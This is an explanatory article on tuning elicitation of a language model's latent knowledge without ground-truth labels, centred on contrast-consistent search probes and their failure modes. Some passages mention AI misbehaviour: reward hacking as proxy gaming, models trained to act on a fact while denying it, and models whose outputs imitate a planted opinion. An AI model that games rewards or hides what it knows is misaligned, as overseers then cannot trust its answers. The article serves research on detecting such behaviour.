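# Optimizing elicitation without ground truth and the danger of rewarding certainty

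## What does it mean to tune elicitation without ground truth?

Elicitation is the practice of getting an AI model to reveal or use knowledge it already has. Methods include careful prompting, extra training, and tools that measure the numbers inside a model. Most of the work concerns large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions. Researchers normally judge an elicitation method against ground truth, meaning answers known to be correct. When nobody has such answers, they can instead pick a score that doesn't require them, such as the model's confidence or the agreement between its repeated answers, and adjust the method until the score is high. Such a score is called a label-free objective, because a "label" in machine learning is the correct answer attached to an example. This tuning can work well, but it can also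 give false answers a high score.

### What a model represents and what it outputs

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its successive layers turn the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute output probabilities, one for every token that could come next. Sampling means drawing tokens at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Activations can hold information that never appears in the sampled text, and several groups have measured how much.

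In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models and sampled 1,000 answers per question. They defined a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs, one correct answer and one incorrect, in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. They measured "external" knowledge with scores based on output probabilities and "internal" knowledge with a classifier that reads the model's activations. Internal knowledge was higher by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. However, they trained the classifier on questions with known answers, so their result shows that the information is there but not that someone without an answer key could find it.

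Larger models show a similar gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that fact. It counted as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when answering without intermediate reasoning. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

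A very small hint is sometimes enough to correct a model's error. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue, which corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. The hint carries information, so a model may not have known the answer before receiving it, though the models' own sampled reasoning also solved most of the same questions.

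In these cases the model fails to produce information it encodes. A model can also withhold that information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact, such as the user being female, while denying it when asked. The general problem of finding out what a model represents when its outputs give an incomplete picture is called eliciting latent knowledge (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026).

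### Why nobody may have the answers

Ground truth may be unavailable because the task exceeds human ability. People cannot reliably label the proofs, programs or research judgments of a system that does such work better than they do. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) points out that models trained on human labels can imitate human mistakes or learn to produce false claims that people rate highly.

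Labels are also missing when the fact in question is inside the model, such as whether it represents a safety test as a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable, so there is no ground truth to validate a measurement against. Better-qualified annotators would not help, since they cannot observe those beliefs either.

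Experiments on tasks beyond human ability mostly simulate the problem. Researchers take a benchmark with known answers, often called golden labels, hide those labels from the method being tested, and then use them to grade it at the end. They may also run the same model with the golden labels as a ceiling for comparison. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this final grading would be impossible on real tasks beyond human ability.

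### What researchers tune

The smallest thing to tune is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results, and tuning it means choosing the weights.

A prompt can be tuned too, by changing its wording or the worked examples in it. In one method that Canavan and colleagues tested, the model itself labeled the prompt's examples in an earlier round. They determine the model's answer by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

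Other methods change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers, a reward function scores them, and the weights are updated to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning can run without an answer key if the reward is label-free, such as a point for matching the majority of the model's own answers.

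Finally, auditors are people, models or tools that investigate another model for hidden beliefs, goals or faults. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces one such tool, which turns activations into English descriptions. Anthropic has used it to examine its models before release.

### Four families of label-free objective

The usual measure of **confidence** is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. A model that puts 90% on Yes and 10% on No has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one that puts 50% on each has 1 bit. The 90/10 model scores better on a confidence objective, whichever answer is right.

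An **agreement** objective has the model answer the same question many times and favors the most common answer. If seven of ten sampled solutions to an arithmetic problem end in 42, it favors 42. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) notes that this requires answers a program can extract and compare, which suits mathematics and rules out many open-ended tasks.

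A coherence objective scores a whole set of labels at once. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) use mutual predictability. They hide each label in turn, measure the probability the model assigns to it given all the others, and add up the logarithms of those probabilities. For example, if a list of sums is correctly marked True or False, a model that has learned arithmetic can predict any one mark from the rest, but it can't do so if someone assigned the marks by tossing a coin.

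**Reconstruction.** In Anthropic's tool, one copy of a model turns an activation into a text description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Descriptions produced this way can carry information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had the open model Qwen3-8B judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than the text itself. But a good reconstruction score alone would not establish this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026)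 objects that the score compares vectors rather than claims, so a description might help to rebuild the vector without being true.

### The inference the four families share

All four families of methods assume that correct answers tend to have some measurable property S, so they select for S. He and colleagues state openly that methods that reward confidence assume confidence goes with correctness, and that methods that reward agreement assume the same of consistency between samples. Coherence methods assume that the true labels form a pattern the model already represents. Reconstruction methods assume that a description is likely to be accurate if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

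The inference requires both that S correlates with truth before tuning and that it still does after tuning has raised S. Evidence for the correlation before tuning is fairly good, at least for confidence on factual questions. Sok and colleagues found that the entropy of the first answer token separated right answers from wrong ones in all 16 of their models, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

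A stricter standard is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence. Models can partly do this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work from 2022 in which models could estimate whether their own answers were likely to be correct, and larger models did so better. A calibrated model isn't necessarily skilled. A model that gives every yes-or-no question a 50% chance of "yes" is calibrated on a set where half the answers are yes, but it is useless. Measuring calibration also requires an answer key.

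A toy example shows how the correlation can hold before tuning and fail afterwards. A classifier answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to 50 of them is Yes. It gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right. It gives the other 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. So it is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, and its AUROC is 0.70, well within the range that Sok and colleagues found in real models. Someone without the answer key then tunes it to raise its average confidence. One way to reach the maximum is to answer Yes to everything with full confidence, which raises average confidence from 75% to 100% but lowers accuracy from 75% to 50%. A classifier that was fully confident and always right would also have an average confidence of 100%, so the two score the same on this objective.

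The Yes-to-everything classifier does just as well on agreement, since ten samples would give ten Yeses. It also does well on coherence, because any one Yes is easy to predict from the other 99. Wen and colleagues recognized that giving every item the same label inflates mutual predictability, so they added consistency rules, such as that two different answers to one mathematics problem cannot both be true. Giving every item the same description would fail at reconstruction, because one fixed description cannot distinguish different activations. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that nothing in the reconstruction objective forces the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To keep it readable, they rely on how they initialize the two copies and on a penalty during training.

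The toy classifier is a case of proxy gaming. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they want, and gaming occurs when the proxy rises but what they want does not. This can happen without any intent to cheat. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of recommender systems built to maximize the time people spend on a platform, as an approximation of the quality of what they see there. In reinforcement learning, proxy gaming is usually called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people or systems aim at it directly.

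*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal over the behavior of some base policy, the system before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true goal worse served than it was under the base policy. In one example, a traffic simulator uses average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two correlate over ordinary human driving, but when reinforcement learning maximizes speed directly, the correlation breaks down and commutes get worse than under the base policy. The paper also proves that a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in the true goal. The strength of the optimization therefore matters a good deal, and picking the more confident of two answers a model already gives is much milder than updating its weights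 thousands of times.

How far the correlation decays also depends on the errors in the proxy. The paper *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on selecting for increasingly extreme scores. Selection stays useful if extreme scores come mainly from extremely good outcomes. As extreme errors become more common relative to extremely good outcomes, the correlation falls to zero and can then turn negative, at which point further optimization does harm. Someone tuning without ground truth usually cannot tell which of these conditions holds, because measuring the errors would require the missing labels.

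### Older roots

The idea of learning from a model's own confidence is older than language models. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio trained classifiers on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Their objective rewarded correct predictions on the labeled examples and subtracted λ times the entropy of the predictions on the unlabeled ones. They stated that unlabeled data help only under an assumption, in this case that the classes are well separated. Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) uses a simpler method, which takes the class to which the network gives the highest probability for each unlabeled image and trains on it as if it were the true label. Lee showed that this amounts to entropy minimization. With 600 labeled handwritten digits, pseudo-labeling cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%. Much later work in computer vision, surveyed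 in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), builds on Lee's method.

Both methods kept some true labels, which were useful for checking assumptions as well as for training. In one of Grandvalet and Bengio's tests, the data fell into two clusters, but the boundary between the classes cut through the middle of each, which made the assumption of separation false. Cross-validation, which checks each candidate setting against held-out labeled examples, set λ close to zero, and the classifier performed almost as if the unlabeled data were not there. Without any labels, researchers can't use this check to discover that a method's assumption is false.

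## How can a probe look for truth with no labels?

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to train a probe without labels, and most later work on label-free probes starts from it. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. CCS searches a model's activations for a direction that has this property across many yes-or-no questions. It doesn't change the model's weights or use the model's own answers.

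### Building the probe

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that are identical except for the answer at the end. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". CCS then runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the last token, which gives one vector for each text. Other opposites also work, such as "Positive" and "Negative", which Burns and colleagues used for reviews.

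The two vectors differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. The difference in wording is the same in every pair, so a probe could easily pick it up instead of truth. To remove it, Burns and colleagues normalize the two sets separately, subtracting the average Yes vector from each Yes vector and the average No vector from each No vector.

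Suppose one number in the activations is 5 higher when the text ends in "Yes" and 1 higher when the text is true. The number is then 6 for true Yes texts, 5 for false Yes texts, 1 for true No texts and 0 for false No texts. If the correct answer to half of the questions is Yes, the average is 5.5 for the Yes texts and 0.5 for the No texts. Subtracting each group's average from its own texts leaves +0.5 for every true text and −0.5 for every false text, whether it ends in "Yes" or "No".

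This works so neatly only because the answers are balanced. If the correct answer to every question were Yes, every Yes text would read 6 and every No text 0, and the subtraction would leave only zeros. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, which requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that the method may therefore not be truly unsupervised.

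The linear probe adds a constant to the weighted sum of the normalized activations and passes the total through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95 and −3 becomes 0.05. The result, written *p*+ for the Yes text and *p*− for the No text, stands for the probability that the text is true.

Both *p*+ and 1 − *p*− estimate the probability that the answer to the question is Yes. They can differ, so CCS averages them. If *p*+ is 0.8 and *p*− is 0.3, the average of 0.8 and 0.7 is 0.75, and the predicted answer is Yes.

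### The loss

Training consists of choosing the weights and the constant that minimize a loss, a score for which lower is better. For each contrast pair the loss is

(*p*+ − (1 − *p*−))² + min(*p*+, *p*−)²

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. The part before the plus sign between the squares is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The rest is the confidence term, which is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

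| *p*+ | *p*− | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe that returns 0.5 for every text is perfectly consistent but useless, so the loss includes a confidence term that penalizes it. The confidence term would not be enough alone, because it would be zero for a probe that returned 0 for every text, even though that probe treats both answers to every question as false. The consistency term adds 1 to that probe's loss.

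Some useless probes still have a loss below 0.25. Roger (2023) pointed out in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that a probe that returns 0.4 for every text has a loss of only 0.2, the lowest for any constant. When Roger retrained CCS probes and measured their loss on new questions, it was sometimes above 0.2. The probes had overfitted, or adapted too closely to their training questions, and often rated both answers to a new question as true or both as false.

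Many of the probes' final answers were still right. The average of *p*+ and 1 − *p*− is above 0.5 whenever *p*+ is larger than *p*−, so a probe that returns 0.9 and 0.8 still answers Yes, despite a loss of 1.13. In a reply to Roger's post, Collin Burns wrote that accuracy matters quite a bit more than loss, since CCS is essentially a way of sorting examples into two clusters. That is reasonable when researchers have labels to measure accuracy. Without labels, they can see only the loss, which was a poor guide to accuracy here.

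### Which group is true?

The top and bottom rows of the table have the same loss but give opposite answers, because swapping *p*+ and *p*− never changes the loss. A probe that gets every question right can therefore have the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. CCS can separate true answers from false ones, but its loss doesn't determine which group is true.

Researchers usually settle this sign ambiguity with labels. Burns and colleagues scored both assignments on the test questions and kept the more accurate one. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues similarly chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC.

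Choosing the probe's sign takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it affects what counts as a good result. Roger tested untrained linear probes with random weights, and they averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so such probes would average 50% without the choice of sign. With it, a probe that is right 25% of the time can be flipped to be right 75% of the time. Roger concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes rather than coin tosses. Burns agreed, but noted that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts the errors to a fifth.

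In principle, we can find the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Cats are reptiles" in the other. If the groups track truth, exactly one of the statements is true, so the combined statement "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false. The group the probe puts it in is therefore the group of false statements. Burns and colleagues described this idea in an appendix but did not use it in their evaluations. The method requires a model that can judge combined statements as well as simple ones.

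### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering review sentiment, article topics, logical entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, and trained on 60% of them without labels. They used about nine differently worded prompts per dataset. They trained each probe ten times from different starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

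The researchers mainly compared their method with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question without worked examples and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. Models often favor one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers also tested a version in which they shifted the threshold until each answer came up half the time. They call this "calibrated" zero-shot, although it doesn't involve checking confidence against accuracy. They also trained a probe with the correct labels to estimate the highest accuracy a probe could reach.

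| Model | Zero-shot, shifted threshold | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS did much worse than prompting on T0, with 77.6% accuracy against 90.5%. On the other five models, CCS led by 4 points on average, but without T5 the lead would be less than 2 points. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for prompting.

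A probe might reach these accuracies by picking up a quirk of each dataset, such as one label being more common. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

Another possibility is that CCS merely recovers the answer the model was about to give. To test this, the researchers used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words and placed the label in the middle of the prompt, so that the output at the last token should carry little information about the label. On Amazon reviews, CCS was 93.7% accurate, while the best method they found for using the outputs was 71.6% accurate.

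In one test, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead models by putting absurd questions and answers before each real question, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped a model would imitate the false answers in its output while still representing the truth internally. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

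This evidence is weaker than it first seems. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect to the absurd one, so the researchers acknowledged that UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual, not because the model was imitating falsehoods. The good result also came only from activations in UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. With activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, the prefix lowered CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for prompting. The researchers did not test CCS on models that actively lie.

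### How much does the loss contribute?

Burns and colleagues also tried a much simpler method on the same contrast pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the top principal component. They subtracted each normalized No vector from the matching Yes vector, found the top component of these differences, and split the questions by whether their differences fell above or below zero along it. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. It did better than CCS on RoBERTa (65.7% vs. 62.1%) and worse on T5 (68.3% vs. 71.5%).

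Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, relay an estimate that PCA is about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Since guessing gives 50% accuracy, a stricter comparison would count only the accuracy above that, which makes PCA 95% as effective. By either measure, the contrast pairs and their normalization seem to account for most of CCS's accuracy, and its special loss adds little.

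CCS and PCA also tend to give the same answers. Two independent methods, each right 80% of the time, would agree on 68% of questions, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Farquhar and colleagues did this calculation with the actual accuracies of CCS and PCA, and in every case the two agreed more often than independent methods would.

Farquhar and colleagues describe PCA as ignoring consistency entirely, but that goes too far when PCA runs on differences within contrast pairs. Let *X* be the position of a Yes vector along some direction and *Y* the position of the matching No vector. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, use a breakdown by Belrose and colleagues of the quantity that PCA maximizes:

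Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

Normalization has made the averages of *X* and *Y* zero, so their variances are large when the vectors lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The covariance is negative when *X* and *Y* tend to have opposite signs, which resembles consistency, and subtracting a negative covariance raises the total. PCA on the differences therefore favors roughly the same two properties as the CCS loss. The near-tie suggests that the exact formula matters little once a method uses the pairs, not that consistency is irrelevant.

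PCA can also fail where CCS works. Schouten and Bloem tested both on Llama-2-7B, taking activations either at the answer or at the full stop after it. At the answer, the two methods scored nearly the same on the datasets where CCS was reliable. At the full stop, PCA scored 56% on a dataset of comparisons, 51% on one about cities and 53% on one of Amazon reviews, while the median CCS probe scored 92%, 98% and 93%. The information was still in the differences, but in the second or fourth principal component instead of the first. PCA is a good substitute for CCS only when truth is the largest remaining difference within the pairs.

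### Confidence as a margin

Schouten and Bloem tested which part of the loss matters by removing each term in turn on five datasets where full CCS reached 87–100% accuracy. Accuracy was 81–100% with the confidence term alone, but only 60–70% with the consistency term alone. They then ruled out the useless probe that returns 0.5 for everything by other means, such as fixing the overall length of the weights. Even then, the consistency term alone reached at most 77% on any dataset, so the confidence term must do more than exclude that probe.

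A linear probe divides the activations with a flat boundary. Its reading is exactly 0.5 on the boundary and approaches 0 or 1 only far from it. Scaling up the weights is one way to raise confidence. For example, doubling the weights and the constant turns a reading of 0.73 into 0.88 without changing any answers. If the length of the weight vector is fixed, the probe can become more confident only by pointing in a direction along which the activations are more spread out.

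Schouten and Bloem found this effect in their probes. On movie reviews, probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the top principal component of the activations, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Probes trained with only the consistency term barely aligned with the leading components. A probe can easily be consistent along a direction where the activations vary little, because all its outputs are close to 0.5.

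*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the confidence term as a form of margin maximization. A margin is the distance between a classifier's boundary and the nearest points on either side. If four activations lie at −3.1, −2.9, 2.8 and 3.2 along some direction, a boundary at 3.0 would fall between the last two and give them readings of 0.45 and 0.55. A boundary at 0 would leave every point at least 2.8 away, with readings below 0.06 or above 0.94. The confidence term favors the boundary at 0. This preference for wide gaps reflects the assumption Grandvalet and Bengio stated in 2004, that the classes are well separated.

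Shrivastava and colleagues tested a probe inspired by mutual predictability, the coherence score that rewards labels a model can predict from one another. It did about as well as CCS and often came very close to a probe trained with labels. They found this unsurprising in hindsight, because they regard mutual predictability in a probe as another form of margin maximization. They were more surprised that margin maximization works so well on such datasets, which they note were not designed to make it fail. A wide gap shows that the activations fall into two groups, but the groups could differ in something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss.

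## Why can such a probe find something other than truth?

A probe can achieve a low CCS loss by tracking something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved this with two theorems, then trained probes that tracked a random word or a fictional character's opinion instead of the right answer.

### Two theorems about the loss

The first theorem shows that a probe returning only 0 or 1 can track any yes-or-no property of the questions and have a loss as low as that of a perfect truth probe. For example, a probe could answer Yes exactly when a question contains the letter *k*. It would return *p*+ = 1 and *p*− = 0 for every question with a *k*, and *p*+ = 0 and *p*− = 1 for every question without one. The two values always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too.

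Real CCS probes never quite reach 0 or 1, because a sigmoid produces their readings. The second theorem covers them, using a slightly different loss. The original confidence term rewards readings near 0 but not readings near 1, which is why the best constant probe returns 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with a symmetric version:

min(*p*+, *p*−, 1 − *p*+, 1 − *p*−)²

Any trained probe can be turned into one that reports any chosen yes-or-no property at exactly the same loss. Wherever the probe's answer disagrees with the property, we replace each of its two readings with 1 minus that reading. For example, readings of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. Their sum goes from 0.1 above 1 to 0.1 below, so the consistency term stays at 0.01. The confidence term still compares the same four numbers (0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8), so it stays at 0.04. But the average of *p*+ and 1 − *p*− falls from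 0.75 to 0.25, which changes the answer from Yes to No.

The sign ambiguity of CCS is the special case in which every answer flips, and one bit of information from the labels resolves it. Under the theorem, however, any subset of the answers can flip. For 1,000 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and each has a probe with the same loss.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can't express most of them unless the model encodes the property along some direction. Which probe CCS learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to settle on one solution when several fit the data equally well. Farquhar and colleagues note that this bias could depend on the prompt, the model or the optimization algorithm, and that there is no robust argument that any of these favors truth. If CCS finds truth,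 that is an empirical fact about particular models and datasets and does not follow from the loss.

One hypothesis is that unsupervised methods such as PCA and CCS find the most salient feature, meaning the most prominent one in the activations. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) defines a salient feature as a direction along which the data have high variance. PCA finds such directions, and the confidence term of CCS also favors them.

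### Banana or Shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested the hypothesis on T5-11B, on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They used film reviews, reading-comprehension questions and a topic-classification task. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which here sorts points into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

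The first experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews' sentiment well without the extra words. With them, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy, while others trained on the same data did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

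The effect varied by task and model. In the topic task, the right answer was still more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the added word, and PCA and k-means still found the right answer. The instruction-trained T5 was also less affected, though some of its CCS probes still learned the random words.

It may seem odd that a probe could learn these words at all. Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that returned 1 for every Banana text would rate both answers as true and have a high loss. Laurito and colleagues explain how the word can still affect the probe. They cite evidence that models represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and 0 for the other two combinations:

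| End of the text | Activation | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | 1 | +0.5 |
| negative, Banana | 0 | −0.5 |
| positive, Shed | 0 | −0.5 |
| negative, Shed | 1 | +0.5 |

The average is 0.5 for both the "positive" and the "negative" texts, so normalization doesn't remove the pattern. After normalization, one text in each pair is at +0.5 and the other at −0.5, which is what CCS searches for. A probe along this direction labels every Banana review "positive" and every Shed review "negative".

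Truth in this task is also a combination of the label with something else, because a text is true when its label matches the sentiment of the review. A stronger normalization that removed every such combination would therefore remove truth too.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that a real dataset is unlikely to contain anything as drastic as the random words. In their second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and presented a randomly chosen verdict on each review as hers. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several mentions in the instruction-trained T5.

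This does not prove that the probes read the model's representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word in her verdict matches the last word of the text.

The third experiment removed that shortcut. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the prompt contained worked examples answered by Alice. In the modified version, she was an anti-capitalist who deliberately chose the wrong topic when the text was about a company and answered correctly otherwise. She gave no opinion on the final text, which was about a company half the time. Almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla followed Alice's pattern. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, although Alice's bias was visible as a separate grouping in the activations.

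Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on smaller models and found weaker effects. When Alice stated her opinion, only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed it, though the probes' average accuracy on sentiment was just 56%. When her opinion was implied, they could not reproduce the original result on any of the three models.

The implied-opinion test on Mistral-7B is a good result for label-free probes. Alice's bias lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers about companies from 96% to 39%, but PCA still classified 100% of those texts correctly. The probe identified the right topic even when the output imitated Alice, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. Laurito and colleagues think model size most likely explains the difference from Chinchilla, which is about ten times larger and may represent Alice's bias more cleanly. If they are right, the problem could get worse as models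 grow, but a comparison between two different models can't establish that.

Farquhar and colleagues expect probes to keep finding other agents' beliefs even if researchers add stricter consistency requirements. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Such beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so a consistency test would not exclude them. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt Burns's suggestion that a model would contain so few truth-like features that researchers could list them and identify the right one.

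### The wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment without a planted distraction, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared a plain true-or-false prompt with two longer ones. One told the model to take each question literally and avoid common myths. The other said that a fictional Professor Smith had been given those same instructions. Both longer prompts improved accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means, but the differences were less systematic on the T5 models.

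Laurito and colleagues considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and their own results on it varied too much to support a conclusion. They found a clearer pattern on CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false statements. These are the average accuracies for Mistral-7B:

| Probe | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
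| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

The probe trained with labels did equally well with all three prompts, so a linear probe could extract the same amount of information about truth whichever wording was used. But the wording changed how easily a label-free method found that information. Someone without labels could not see the 13-point gap for PCA, so they would have no principled reason to prefer one prompt to another.

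### A test with less artificial distractions

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues examined whether most of these failures occurred because the experimenters had planted a distraction. They tested a wider range of methods and included some datasets whose distracting features occur naturally. They used Llama 3.1, mostly the 8-billion-parameter version, without the additional training that turns a language model into an assistant. Each method had to judge a statement true or false without intermediate reasoning.

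| Method | How it works | Correct labels used in training or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Asks the question alone | None |
| Random few-shot prompting | Adds worked examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Adds examples that the model labeled in earlier rounds | None |
| Random probe | Uses random weights | None |
| CCS and PCA | Train on unlabeled contrast pairs | None |
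| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains on simple comparisons of numbers | For the easy task only |
| Golden few-shot prompting | Adds correctly labeled examples | For the task itself |
| Supervised probe | Trains on correctly labeled activations | For the task itself |

The last two methods served as ceilings. The label-free probes also had some help from labels, which the researchers used to choose the probes' sign and to pick the layer that supplied the activations. They picked the layer where CCS worked best on an unmodified mathematics dataset. A user without an answer key could not pick the layer this way, which makes the probes' failures more notable.

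Ensembles of many probes and a mixture of CCS with easy labels each helped in some cases, but not reliably.

The first test used school-level mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K. Each prompt gave one correct and one incorrect solution and claimed that the first was more correct than the second. The researchers added a distracting feature to one of the solutions, chosen at random. In one version, the user mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution, which is a cue for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with people's stated views. In the other versions, the chosen solution had extra punctuation or was in the past or future tense.

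Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy with the professor's opinion, but most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation and within 2 with the changed tense. So an irrelevant pattern in the data does not always cause a large drop in accuracy. Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the professor's opinion did more damage because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That fits the results, but the evidence that the opinion is more salient is mostly the drop in accuracy that its salience is supposed to explain.

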